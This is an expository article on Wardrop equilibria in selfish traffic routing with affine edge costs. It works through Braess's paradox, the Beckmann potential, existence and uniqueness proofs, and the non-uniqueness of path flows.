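# Wardrop Equilibria in Single-Commodity Selfish Routing with Affine Edge Costs: Existence, Uniqueness and the Linear System That Determines Them

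## The routing model and Wardrop's condition

Selfish routing studies traffic in which every traveller picks their own fastest route on a network whose routes slow down as they fill up. The traffic can be cars on roads or packets on a telecommunication network. It is in a Wardrop equilibrium when nobody can save time by switching to another route. In the simplest interesting case, there is one origin and one destination, and the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with the traffic on it. If we know which roads to include, we can then find the equilibrium by solving a system of linear equations.

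The idea of a Wardrop equilibrium predates Wardrop. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described two roads, one prone to congestion and one not. He seems to have meant them as a case of diminishing returns, but later writers read the example as the first account of drivers dividing themselves badly between routes. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) credits two other forerunners, Kohl and Knight, with the equilibrium notion. The statement now usually cited comes from *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952), a long paper mostly about speeds, overtaking and traffic signals, which spends only a few pages on it. *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955), a RAND report that became a book in 1956, recast the equilibrium as an optimisation problem. *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*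 (Boyce, 2013) dates that work to 1952–54. For decades the subject belonged mainly to transport planners. Computer scientists took it up around 2000, after Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed in 1999 to measure the damage done by selfish behaviour as the ratio of the cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest achievable cost. Roughgarden and Tardos bounded that ratio for affine costs in 2002, and *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) traces the large literature that followed.

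### The network and its flows

The model starts from a directed graph, a finite set of vertices (junctions) joined by edges (one-way stretches of road). One vertex is the origin $s$ and another is the destination $t$. Traffic must get from $s$ to $t$ at a fixed rate $d > 0$, called the demand, which could be measured in thousands of vehicles per hour.

Travellers move along simple paths, meaning paths that visit no vertex twice. Nothing is lost by ignoring the others, because edge costs are never negative and so a detour in a circle cannot save anybody time. A finite graph has finitely many simple paths from $s$ to $t$. The path flow $f_P$ is the amount of traffic that takes the whole path $P$, and the path flows must satisfy

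$$f_P \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } P, \qquad \sum_P f_P = d.$$

Several paths may share an edge. The edge flow $x_e$ is the total traffic that all of them together put on the edge $e$:

$$x_e = \sum_{P \ni e} f_P .$$

Path flows therefore determine edge flows. The reverse can fail, since two different sets of path flows sometimes load every edge identically.

The best-known example in the field has only four vertices. Dietrich Braess published it in German in 1968, and an English version is available from Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. With the vertices relabelled $s$, $u$, $w$ and $t$, the edges are these:

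| Edge | Cost at flow $x$ | Slope | Offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s \to u$ | $10x$ | 10 | 0 |
| $u \to t$ | $x + 50$ | 1 | 50 |
| $s \to w$ | $x + 50$ | 1 | 50 |
| $w \to t$ | $10x$ | 10 | 0 |
| $u \to w$ | $x + 10$ | 1 | 10 |

The demand is 6. There are three simple paths: $s \to u \to t$, $s \to w \to t$, and the middle path $s \to u \to w \to t$. The flow on edge $s \to u$ is the sum of the flows on the first and middle paths, and the flow on $w \to t$ is the sum of the flows on the second and middle paths. Each of the other three edges lies on only one path.

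### What the costs mean

An affine edge cost has the form

$$c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e, \qquad a_e \ge 0,\ b_e \ge 0.$$

The offset $b_e$ is the free-flow time, the time it takes to travel the edge when it is empty. The slope $a_e$ measures congestion, since each extra unit of flow adds $a_e$ to the travel time of everyone on the edge. In Braess's network, $s \to u$ is like a short bridge that takes no time to cross when empty but slows as soon as traffic arrives, while $u \to t$ is like a long, wide road that is slow even when empty but barely slower at rush hour. The slope may also be zero, which gives a constant edge, whose cost does not depend on its flow, though Braess's network has no such edges.

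The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its edges at the current edge flows:

$$c_P(f) = \sum_{e \in P} \left(a_e x_e + b_e\right).$$

The problem is nontrivial because the cost of a path also depends on traffic using other paths that share an edge with it.

Affine costs are a simplification that Wardrop did not use. He took the speed on route $i$ to fall linearly with flow, which makes the journey time $b_i/(1 - q_i/p_i)$, where $q_i$ is the added flow, $b_i$ the journey time when that added flow is zero, and $p_i$ a constant of the route. The journey time starts at $b_i$ and grows without bound as $q_i$ approaches $p_i$. An affine cost with offset $b_i$ and slope $b_i/p_i$ is tangent to this curve at zero flow and then falls below it. It is a fair approximation in light traffic but greatly underestimates the journey time near saturation, because it stays finite at any flow and so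 gives the road no capacity limit. Researchers still use affine costs because they are tractable. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, rely on them to compute revenue-maximising tolls on test networks of up to 74 nodes.

### Wardrop's condition

Wardrop asked how a given flow of traffic would divide among several alternative routes. He proposed that the journey times on all the routes in use are equal, and shorter than the time a single vehicle would take on any unused route. He reasoned that traffic tends to settle down where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". His second criterion, that the average journey time be as small as possible, describes what a planner would want, but drivers have no particular reason to bring it about. In only a short paragraph, Wardrop suggests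 that the same two criteria apply to networks, where routes overlap.

In symbols, a flow $f$ is a Wardrop equilibrium if

$$c_P(f) \le c_Q(f) \quad \text{for every path } P \text{ with } f_P > 0 \text{ and every path } Q.$$

If two paths both carry traffic, the inequality holds in both directions and their costs are equal. All used paths thus have one common cost, the equilibrium cost $\lambda$, and the condition can take a second form:

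$$c_P(f) = \lambda \ \text{ if } f_P > 0, \qquad c_P(f) \ge \lambda \ \text{ if } f_P = 0.$$

Wardrop required unused routes to be strictly slower than used ones, whereas the modern definition, given by the inequality above, lets them tie. Without ties, some networks would have no equilibrium. Suppose two parallel roads have costs $x$ and $x + 1$, and the demand is 1. If everyone takes the first road, both roads cost 1 and nobody gains by moving, but this flow is not an equilibrium under the strict version, and neither is any other flow.

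For Braess's network with demand 6, put 2 units on each of the three paths. The edges $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ then carry 4 units each and the other three edges carry 2. The costs are

- $s \to u \to t$: $40 + 52 = 92$,
- $s \to w \to t$: $52 + 40 = 92$,
- $s \to u \to w \to t$: $40 + 12 + 40 = 92$.

All three paths carry traffic and have the same cost, so this flow is a Wardrop equilibrium with $\lambda = 92$. A traveller reaches $u$ at time 40 and $w$ at time 52, whether they go to $w$ directly from $s$ or through $u$.

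If 3 units take each outer path and none take the middle path, each outer path costs $30 + 53 = 83$, which is better for everyone than 92. But the unused middle path would cost $30 + 10 + 30 = 70$. A driver who knows this will switch to it, so the flow is not an equilibrium.

One can follow what happens as drivers defect. Suppose $m$ units have moved to the middle path, half of them from each side. The edges $s \to u$ and $w \to t$ now carry $3 + m/2$ each, and a little arithmetic gives

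$$\text{outer paths: } 83 + 4.5\,m, \qquad \text{middle path: } 70 + 11\,m.$$

Each driver who switches to the middle path makes every path slower, including the one they left, because the middle path uses both of the congestible edges. While $m$ is below 2, the middle path costs less and drivers keep moving to it. At $m = 2$ both expressions equal 92. Above 2 the middle path costs more, so drivers would move back. At $m = 4$, for example, it costs 114 and the outer paths cost 101. Without the edge $u \to w$, the 3–3 split would have been the equilibrium, so adding the edge makes every driver slower. This is the paradox that made Braess's paper famous.

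### Why one traveller's own effect drops out

The drivers in this calculation compared paths at their current costs. A real driver who switches to another road adds one car to it and so slows it slightly. Wardrop's condition can omit this effect because the traffic is nonatomic, meaning that it consists of infinitely many units, each too small to change any cost alone.

How much this idealisation matters becomes clear from a game with finitely many players. Let each player control an amount $w$ of traffic and send all of it down a single path. When a player moves from $P$ to $Q$, the edges common to both paths keep their flow, and each edge that lies only on $Q$ gains $w$. The player is content to stay on $P$ if

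$$c_P(f) \le c_Q(f) + w \sum_{e \in Q \setminus P} a_e .$$

If this holds for all players and all alternatives, the flow is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. The condition differs from Wardrop's only in the last term, which is the player's own contribution to congestion.

That term can determine whether a split is an equilibrium. Suppose the 3–3 split in Braess's network comes from two players of weight 3. A player who switches to the middle path adds 3 units to two edges with slopes 1 and 10, so their cost rises from 83 to $70 + 33 = 103$. The split that failed above is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It is still one with four players of weight 1.5, since switching would raise a player's cost to 86.5, but not with six players of weight 1, since switching would lower it to 81. The split is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's weight is at least $13/11$,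 about a fifth of all the traffic.

We can fix the total demand $d$, take a sequence of such games in which the player size $w$ goes to zero, and pick a Nash equilibrium in each. The path flows lie between 0 and $d$, so some subsequence of them converges. Any path with positive flow in the limit also has positive flow far enough along the subsequence, so the inequality above applies to it there. As $w$ goes to zero, the extra term in that inequality vanishes, which leaves Wardrop's condition for the limiting flow.

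This argument covers players of equal size who each settle on one path. If players randomise, the edge flows are random. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues proved the general statement, with unequal weights and mixed strategies, in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020). If the largest weight goes to zero while total demand converges, every limit point of the expected equilibrium flows is a Wardrop equilibrium. The randomness disappears because the variance of an edge flow is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, which is at most a quarter of the largest weight times the demand. Haurie and Marcotte obtained the first result of this kind in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), but for players who can split their traffic over several paths.

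The convergence is not especially fast. Cominetti and colleagues give the example of two identical parallel roads and $n$ players of weight $d/n$ who each toss a coin to choose a road. The expected flow on each road is $d/2$, as in the Wardrop equilibrium, with a standard deviation of $d/(2\sqrt{n})$. That is 5% of the demand for a hundred players and 0.5% for ten thousand. As *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) points out, having many players is also not enough by itself, because each player's influence on congestion has to vanish. For example, a game with a million commuters and one fleet that sends a third of all traffic down a single road is not nonatomic.

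The randomness remains in a different limit, where players keep a fixed size but each is on the road only with a small probability. Cominetti and colleagues showed that edge flows then tend to Poisson random variables, whose means form a Wardrop equilibrium for suitably modified costs. Their histograms of Thursday-morning traffic on a Dublin road over two years look roughly Poisson. It seems best to read a Wardrop flow as a description of typical traffic that leaves out day-to-day variation.

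### Assumptions

The model rests on four further assumptions. Demand is fixed, so travellers don't cancel trips or switch to another mode of transport when $\lambda$ is high. Traffic is in a steady state, so the flow on each edge stays constant and queues neither grow nor shrink. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the equilibrium as the state reached after a transient phase in which travellers keep adjusting their routes. Travellers know the current cost of every path, including paths they have never tried. Finally, travellers form a single class, so everyone on an edge experiences the same cost and adds to congestion in the same way.

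Researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, list work on elastic demand, flows that vary over time and boundedly rational route choice, and *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) is about travellers with limited memory. Braess already dropped the assumption of a single class by considering cars and trucks that slow each other down to different degrees. He found that with more than one such group, the equilibrium conditions no longer come from minimising a single function.

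## Why an equilibrium exists

Drivers might keep switching paths forever, because each switch to a cheaper path changes the costs that other drivers face. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) asserted in words that a stable equilibrium exists, one to which traffic returns after a small disturbance, as long as demand doesn't rise with cost. Their book with Winsten gives the mathematics, using a function of the flow that is lowest at an equilibrium, much as a ball's potential energy is lowest where it rests at the bottom of a bowl. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten’s Studies*, point out that the three also had mechanics in mind. Their model let demand respond to cost. According to Boyce and colleagues, they discussed fixed demand but did not formulate that case mathematically, and Jorgensen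 did so independently in a 1963 master's thesis.

### The Beckmann potential

For affine costs, the Beckmann potential of a flow with edge flows $x_e$ is

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \left( \tfrac{1}{2} a_e x_e^2 + b_e x_e \right).$$

Each term is the area under the edge's cost line between zero and $x_e$. Suppose drivers join an edge one after another, and each incurs the edge's cost at the moment of joining, regardless of who joins later. The potential is the sum of these hypothetical costs over all edges. Drivers don't incur these costs in the model, nor do they try to minimise their sum.

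Now move an amount $\varepsilon$ of traffic from a path $P$ to a path $Q$. Edges that lie on both paths keep their flow, as do edges that lie on neither. An edge that lies only on $Q$ gains $\varepsilon$, which raises its term by $\varepsilon(a_e x_e + b_e) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_e\varepsilon^2$. An edge that lies only on $P$ loses $\varepsilon$, which changes its term by $-\varepsilon(a_e x_e + b_e) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_e\varepsilon^2$. The total change is

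$$\Delta\Phi = \varepsilon\,(c_Q - c_P) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_{e} a_e ,$$

where the sum runs over the edges that lie on exactly one of the two paths. For small $\varepsilon$ the first term dominates, so the potential changes by about the amount moved times the difference in cost. If $Q$ is cheaper than $P$, the potential falls, provided that $\varepsilon$ is less than $2(c_P - c_Q)$ divided by that sum of slopes.

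A flow that minimises $\Phi$ among all flows that meet the demand is a Wardrop equilibrium. Suppose instead that, at such a flow, some path $P$ carries traffic and another path $Q$ costs less. Moving a little traffic from $P$ to $Q$ would then lower $\Phi$, which is impossible at a minimum. So no path costs less than a path in use.

In Braess's network with demand 6, once $m$ units have left the 3–3 split for the middle path as before, the potential is

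$$\Phi = 399 - 13\,m + 3.25\,m^2 .$$

The slope of the potential, $-13 + 6.5m$, equals the cost of the middle path minus the cost of an outer path. The potential therefore falls as long as drivers have a reason to switch, and reaches its minimum of 386 at the equilibrium, $m = 2$. If 4 units moved at once, they would overshoot the equilibrium and the potential would return to 399.

The potential is easy to confuse with the total travel cost, which is $\sum_e x_e c_e(x_e) = \sum_e (a_e x_e^2 + b_e x_e)$. The only difference is the factor of one half on the congestion term, but it matters:

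| | 3–3 split | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offset part, $\sum b_e x_e$ | 300 | 220 |
| Congestion part, $\sum a_e x_e^2$ | 198 | 332 |
| Total travel cost | 498 | 552 |
| Beckmann potential | 399 | 386 |

Moving from the 3–3 split to the equilibrium lowers the potential by 13 but raises the total travel cost by 54. The two change in opposite directions because drivers who switch to the middle path incur smaller offsets but add congestion, and the potential includes only half of the congestion cost.

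### A minimum exists

We still have to show that $\Phi$ has a minimum. A function can keep decreasing without reaching a lowest value, like $1/x$ as $x$ grows, but three facts rule this out for $\Phi$.

1. Some flow meets the demand. If at least one path leads from $s$ to $t$, we can send all the traffic down it.
2. The set of path flows is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Every $f_P$ lies between 0 and $d$, and the conditions $f_P \ge 0$ and $\sum_P f_P = d$ still hold in the limit of any convergent sequence of path flows. For Braess's network, this set is a triangle, whose corners correspond to sending all 6 units down a single path.
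3. The potential is a quadratic polynomial in the path flows, so it is continuous.

The objective is continuous and the set of feasible flows is compact, so a minimiser exists whenever there is a path from the origin to the destination, and that minimiser is an equilibrium. With affine costs, this holds for any demand, even if some or all edge costs are constant. Wang and colleagues give the same argument for several origin–destination pairs and any continuous, nondecreasing edge costs, using an objective that sums $\int_0^{x_e} c_e(z)\,dz$ over the edges.

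Since $a_e \ge 0$, the potential $\Phi$ is a convex quadratic function, and the constraints are linear. Minimising $\Phi$ is therefore a convex quadratic program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Anjos and Neto relax the constraints, requiring only that $x_e$ be at least the traffic that the paths put on edge $e$. This leaves the set of allowed flows unbounded, so they recover compactness by capping each $x_e$ at the total demand. The cap does not change the minimum, because raising $x_e$ above the actual traffic never lowers $\Phi$.

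### The variational inequality

For nondecreasing costs, every equilibrium minimises $\Phi$. The argument above does not establish this, but it follows from a useful inequality.

Take an equilibrium with edge flows $x$ and cost $\lambda$, and freeze every edge cost at its equilibrium value $c_e(x_e)$. Every path now costs at least $\lambda$, however much traffic it carries. Any flow that meets the demand therefore costs at least $\lambda d$ in total at these frozen prices. The equilibrium flow uses only paths that cost $\lambda$, so it costs exactly $\lambda d$. Hence

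$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)\, x_e \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(x_e)\, y_e \qquad \text{for every feasible edge flow } y.$$

This is a variational inequality. Boyce and colleagues trace it to an alternative formulation of the equilibrium by Smith in 1979, which Dafermos identified as a variational inequality in 1980. The converse also holds. If $x$ satisfies the inequality, let $y$ be the flow obtained by moving $\varepsilon$ units from a used path $P$ to a path $Q$. The inequality then reduces to $0 \le \varepsilon(c_Q - c_P)$, so $c_P \le c_Q$, which is Wardrop's condition.

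Both sides of the inequality use the equilibrium's edge costs. In Braess's network with a demand of 6, sending three units down each outer path has a total cost of 498 at that flow's own edge costs, less than the equilibrium's 552. At the equilibrium's edge costs, the same split also totals 552, because all three paths cost 92. With a demand of 2, the two sides differ. Braess and colleagues give the equilibrium, in which everyone takes the middle path at a cost of 52, for a total of 104. At the same edge costs, each outer path would cost 70, so sending one unit down each would total 140.

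For affine costs, a direct calculation gives

$$\Phi(y) - \Phi(x) = \sum_e c_e(x_e)(y_e - x_e) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_e a_e (y_e - x_e)^2 .$$

If $x$ is an equilibrium, the variational inequality makes the first sum nonnegative, and the second sum is nonnegative because the slopes are. So $\Phi(y) \ge \Phi(x)$ for every feasible $y$, and every equilibrium minimises the potential. In Braess's network with demand 6, the first sum is zero when $y$ is the 3–3 split, so the second sum equals $\Phi(y) - \Phi(x) = 399 - 386 = 13$. The next section examines whether the second sum can vanish, which determines whether more than one flow can attain the minimum.

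This half of the argument needs slopes of at least zero. Suppose the demand is 1 and two parallel roads each have cost $2 - x$, so both get faster with use. An even split is an equilibrium, since both roads cost 1.5, but it has the largest possible potential, 1.75. Putting everyone on one road gives a potential of 1.5. Minimisers are still equilibria in such cases, as Correa and Stier-Moses note, so existence doesn't depend on increasing costs.

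### Conditions for each edge

Wardrop's condition compares whole paths, and even a moderately large network has too many paths to list. An equivalent set of conditions uses only one number per vertex and one inequality per edge.

To find it, we write the quadratic program in terms of edge flows. Inflow must equal outflow at every vertex, except that $d$ units of traffic start at $s$ and end at $t$. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\pi_v$ to this balance at each vertex $v$. An edge $e = (v,w)$ takes its flow out of $v$ and brings it into $w$, so the terms of the Lagrangian that contain $x_e$ are

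$$\tfrac{1}{2} a_e x_e^2 + \left(b_e - \pi_w + \pi_v\right) x_e .$$

Since the program is convex with linear constraints, a flow is optimal exactly when, for some choice of multipliers, each $x_e \ge 0$ minimises its own expression. At a positive minimiser the derivative $a_e x_e + b_e - \pi_w + \pi_v$ is zero. At $x_e = 0$ it only has to be nonnegative. This gives

$$\pi_w - \pi_v \le c_e(x_e) \ \text{ for every edge } e = (v,w), \quad \text{with equality if } x_e > 0 .$$

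Only differences between the $\pi$'s matter, so we may set $\pi_s = 0$. The numbers $\pi_v$ are then called vertex potentials. They differ from the Beckmann potential, which is a single number for the whole flow.

These conditions imply Wardrop's. Summing the inequalities along any path from $s$ to $t$ cancels the intermediate $\pi$'s and leaves $\pi_t \le c_P$. If the path carries traffic, equality holds on every edge, so $c_P = \pi_t$. Every used path therefore costs $\pi_t$ and no path costs less, so $\lambda = \pi_t$.

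In the other direction, *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (Klimm and Warode, 2018) starts from an equilibrium and takes $\pi_v$ to be the cost of a cheapest path from $s$ to $v$ at the equilibrium edge costs. The inequality $\pi_w \le \pi_v + c_e(x_e)$ holds because one way to reach $w$ is to take a cheapest path to $v$ and then the edge $e = (v,w)$. If the edge carries traffic, it lies on a used path, which is a cheapest path from $s$ to $t$. The part of this path from $s$ to any vertex on it is also a cheapest path to that vertex, since otherwise a driver could replace it and make the whole trip cheaper. Applying this to $v$ and $w$ gives $\pi_w = \pi_v + c_e(x_e)$. Vertices that cannot be reached from $s$ have no such distance, but they carry no traffic, so we can delete them.

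Edge flows, unlike flows on simple paths, could include traffic that goes around a cycle without ever reaching $t$. The conditions allow this only if every edge on the cycle has slope and offset zero, because adding up the equalities around a cycle that carries flow gives a total cost of zero. Klimm and Warode rule out this remaining case in their definition of an equilibrium.

For Braess's network with demand 6, the vertex potentials at equilibrium are 0, 40, 52 and 92 for $s$, $u$, $w$ and $t$. At the edge costs of the 3–3 split, the cheapest-path costs are 0, 30, 40 and 70. The table compares each edge's cost with the difference between its endpoints:

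| Edge | Equilibrium: cost | Equilibrium: $\pi_w - \pi_v$ | 3–3 split: cost | 3–3 split: difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s \to u$ | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| $u \to t$ | 52 | 52 | 53 | 40 |
| $s \to w$ | 52 | 52 | 53 | 40 |
| $w \to t$ | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| $u \to w$ | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

In the column headings, $v$ is the start of each edge and $w$ is its end. At the 3–3 split, the edges $u \to t$ and $s \to w$ each carry 3 units although each costs 13 more than the difference between its endpoints' potentials, so drivers on them waste 13 units of time. At equilibrium, all five edges satisfy the condition with equality. An edge that does so is called active. It may still carry no traffic if it ties with a route in use. With demand 2, the potentials are 0, 20, 32 and 52, and $s \to w$ is not active because it costs 50 while the potentials of its endpoints differ by 32.

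Cheapest-path costs also tell us how far a flow can be from the minimum of $\Phi$. Pick any trial edge costs $\tau_e \ge b_e$, with $\tau_e = b_e$ on constant edges, and let $D(\tau)$ be the cost of a cheapest path from $s$ to $t$ at these costs. Completing the square on each edge shows that every feasible flow satisfies

$$\Phi(x) \;\ge\; d\,D(\tau) - \sum_{e:\,a_e > 0} \frac{(\tau_e - b_e)^2}{2a_e} .$$

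Maximizing the right-hand side is the dual of the quadratic program. Anjos and Neto derive this dual for affine costs and prove that the bound is tight when $\tau$ consists of the equilibrium edge costs. In Braess's network, these costs give a bound of $6 \cdot 92 - 166 = 386$, which proves that no flow has a lower potential than the equilibrium. The edge costs of the 3–3 split give a bound of only $6 \cdot 70 - 99 = 321$, so that split alone shows that the minimum lies between 321 and 399.

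### What can go wrong if costs jump

The proof relies on the continuity of affine costs. If costs can be discontinuous, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, there is none when a demand of 1 is split between two parallel roads, where the first always costs 1 and the second costs 0 if it carries less than half of the traffic and 2 otherwise. If the second road carries less than half, drivers on the first can lower their cost by switching to it. If it carries half or more, its drivers can lower their cost by switching to the first.

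The potential still has a minimum. Let $y$ be the flow on the second road. The potential, which is the area under the cost curves, equals $1 - y$ for $y$ up to one half and $y$ beyond that, so it is continuous and lowest at $y = 1/2$. The step from minimiser to equilibrium fails because it requires the slope of the potential to equal the difference in path costs, and at $y = 1/2$ the potential has a kink, with slope $-1$ on the left and $+1$ on the right. At this minimum the second road costs 2 and the first costs 1, so drivers on the second road still want to switch to the first.

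One can still reasonably call the even split an equilibrium. In a footnote, Braess allows for jumps by using the upper and lower limits of a path's cost, and states that the existence theorem still holds. At the even split, the second road's limits are 0 and 2, and the first road's cost of 1 lies between them. Correa and Stier-Moses report that equilibria exist even if costs are only lower semicontinuous, which for a nondecreasing cost means that it takes the lower value at each jump. This claim also depends on how equilibrium is defined. If the second road cost 0 at exactly one half, it would have a lower cost than the first road, and Wardrop's condition as stated here would fail. But any positive amount of traffic that moved there would raise its cost to 2, so no group of drivers could gain by moving together.

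### Existence without a potential

The potential exists because congestion is symmetric: an extra unit of traffic on either of two paths $P$ and $Q$ raises the cost of the other by the sum of the slopes on the edges they share. Braess's mix of cars and trucks breaks this symmetry. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) shows that a potential generally fails to exist when players differ in how much congestion they cause.

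Equilibria can exist all the same, and several proofs avoid the potential altogether. Aashtiani and Magnanti (1980), in *Equilibria on a Congested Transportation Network*, write the equilibrium as a complementarity problem, in which each path's flow and its excess cost over the cheapest path are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. With a single origin and destination and fixed demand, their method amounts to adjusting the path flows and a trial cost $u$ by

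$$f_P \to \max\{0,\ f_P + u - c_P(f)\}, \qquad u \to \max\Big\{0,\ u + d - \sum_P f_P\Big\} .$$

If path costs are positive, any flow that these rules leave unchanged is an equilibrium. The proof caps the values so that the rules map a closed box into itself, and shows that the caps create no false solutions. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map of such a box into itself has a fixed point, so an equilibrium exists. Costs must be continuous but need not increase with flow. Schmeidler (1973) had already proved a more general result in game theory. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on payoffs, some equilibrium has every player choosing a single action without randomising. Dupont and colleagues also use a fixed-point theorem, but first add random shocks to each player's costs. They prove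 that an equilibrium exists for every positive shock size, and obtain one without shocks by letting the size shrink to zero.

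## What is unique and what is not

A network can have many Wardrop equilibria at the same demand. Each edge has the same cost in all of them, so the equilibrium cost $\lambda$ is also the same. Each edge with a positive slope also has the same flow in all of them. The equilibria can differ in the flows on edges with constant cost and in how much traffic takes each path.

### Edge costs and edge flows

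Let $x$ and $y$ be the edge flows of two equilibria with the same demand. The variational inequality holds at $x$ with $y$ as the alternative, and at $y$ with $x$ as the alternative:

$$\sum_e c_e(x_e)(y_e - x_e) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_e c_e(y_e)(x_e - y_e) \ge 0 .$$

When we add these inequalities, the offsets cancel, because $c_e(x_e) - c_e(y_e) = a_e(x_e - y_e)$. This leaves

$$\sum_e a_e (x_e - y_e)^2 \le 0 .$$

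No term of this sum is negative, so every term is zero. If $a_e > 0$, then $x_e = y_e$. If $a_e = 0$, the two flows may differ on the edge, but its cost is $b_e$ in both equilibria. Every edge therefore has the same cost in both equilibria.

The same is then true of everything we compute from the edge costs: the cost of each path, $\lambda$, the total travel cost $\lambda d$, the vertex potentials and the set of active edges. In Braess's network all slopes are positive, so the equilibrium edge flows found earlier for demand 6 are the only ones.

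Equilibrium edge costs are unique even when the cost functions aren't affine, and Wang and colleagues give a short proof for continuous, nondecreasing ones. The Beckmann potential is convex and has its minimum at any two equilibria $x$ and $y$, so it is constant on the segment between them, which requires each edge's cost to be constant between $x_e$ and $y_e$. For example, if an edge costs 5 up to 3 units of flow and increasingly more beyond that, its flow can differ between equilibria only if it stays at or below 3. Cominetti and colleagues credit Fukushima (1984) with another proof, which uses the dual program. This program maximises a lower bound on the potential that is strictly concave in the trial costs of the edges with positive slope, so only one set of edge costs can maximise it.

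For affine costs, we can also say how far a flow that is almost an equilibrium can be from the real one. If its potential exceeds the minimum by $\delta$, the formula for $\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)$ in the previous section gives

$$|y_e - x_e| \le \sqrt{2\delta / a_e}$$

on every edge with positive slope. In Braess's network, $\delta = 0.01$ allows an error of about 0.045 on the edges with slope 10, but 0.14 on those with slope 1. The flatter an edge's cost, the less precisely the potential determines its flow.

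If equilibrium edge flows are unique, they should return to exactly their old values after a road closes and reopens. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, reports that some drivers have instead stayed on their new routes. One explanation is that they don't bother to switch for a small saving. Suppose drivers accept any path whose cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the cheapest. In Braess's network with demand 6, the middle and outer paths differ in cost by $|13 - 6.5m|$ when $m$ units have moved from the 3–3 split to the middle path. A tolerance of 1 then allows any $m$ between about 1.85 and 2.15, and a tolerance of 13 allows even the 3–3 split. Edge flows are therefore unique only if drivers respond to arbitrarily small differences in cost.

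### Path flows

Even when all slopes are positive, the edge flows may not determine the path flows. Suppose two parallel roads lead from $s$ to a vertex $v$, and two more lead from $v$ to $t$. Each road costs $x$ at flow $x$, and the demand is 2. At equilibrium every road carries 1 unit and $\lambda = 2$. The four paths can carry these flows, for any $q$ from 0 to 1:

| | then upper road | then lower road |
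| --- | --- | --- |
| First upper road | $q$ | $1-q$ |
| First lower road | $1-q$ | $q$ |

If $q = 1$, every driver who starts on an upper road stays on an upper road. If $q = 0$, every driver changes sides at $v$. Each road has the same flow and cost in both cases, so no driver has a reason to prefer one case to the other.

This can't happen in Braess's network. Each of its three paths has an edge that no other path uses, and the flow on that edge equals the flow on its path.

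More generally, suppose all slopes are positive, and let $k$ edges carry traffic, with $n$ vertices on them and $p$ paths from $s$ to $t$ along them. The flows on these edges must balance at each of the $n-2$ vertices other than $s$ and $t$, so they contain only $k - n + 2$ independent pieces of information about the $p$ path flows. This leaves

$$p - (k - n + 2)$$

degrees of freedom. The formula gives $3 - 3 = 0$ for Braess's network with demand 6, and $4 - 3 = 1$ for two pairs of parallel roads. For ten such pairs in a row, it gives $1024 - 11 = 1013$. Long routes with several independent choices along the way thus leave the path flows almost entirely undetermined.

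Edge flows are enough to predict congestion on a road, but not to determine which routes the traffic on that road takes. Planners study those routes in select link analysis, which *A Day-to-Day Dynamical Approach to the Most Likely User Equilibrium Problem* (2024) names as an application that non-unique path flows may undermine. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the traffic on the first upper road could continue on the second one.

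A popular remedy is to select, among all equilibrium path flows, the one with the highest entropy $-\sum_P f_P \ln f_P$. In the example this gives $q = 1/2$, so a driver's choice at $v$ does not depend on how they got there. The 2024 paper objects that this choice "lacks a solid micro-behavioral foundation", but also notes that it arises as a limit of models in which drivers misjudge travel times. In the version described by the textbook, drivers choose path $P$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\theta c_P}$, where a larger $\theta$ means smaller errors. The resulting flow minimises

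$$\theta\,\Phi + \sum_P f_P \ln f_P .$$

As $\theta$ grows, the potential dominates and the flow approaches an equilibrium, while the entropy term still selects among equilibria with the same potential. This gives the rule some justification, but that justification depends on assuming that the errors are independent across paths, even paths that share most of their edges.

Even if the path flows were unique, they would not determine which users take which route. Milchtaich (2005) points out in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* that two equal-sized groups of identical users can swap routes without disturbing the equilibrium.

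### When some edges are constant

Edges with constant costs can also make the edge flows non-unique. In the simplest example, which Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues mention in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, two parallel roads both always cost 1, so any split of the demand between them is an equilibrium.

To describe all equilibria of a general network, suppose first that it has no directed cycle of free edges, which are edges with slope and offset both zero. Let $x$ and $y$ be two equilibrium edge flows. Since both bring $d$ units from $s$ to $t$, their difference $z = y - x$ is a circulation, meaning an assignment of signed flows to edges in which inflow equals outflow at every vertex. It is zero on edges with positive slope, where $x$ and $y$ agree, and on inactive edges, because both equilibria have the same active edges and use no others. So $x$ and $y$ differ by a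 circulation on active edges with constant cost.

Conversely, we can add any circulation on constant active edges to $x$, provided that no edge flow becomes negative. No edge cost changes, and all traffic still uses active edges, so the result is an equilibrium. The equilibrium edge flows are therefore exactly

$$x + z \ge 0, \qquad z \text{ a circulation on the constant active edges.}$$

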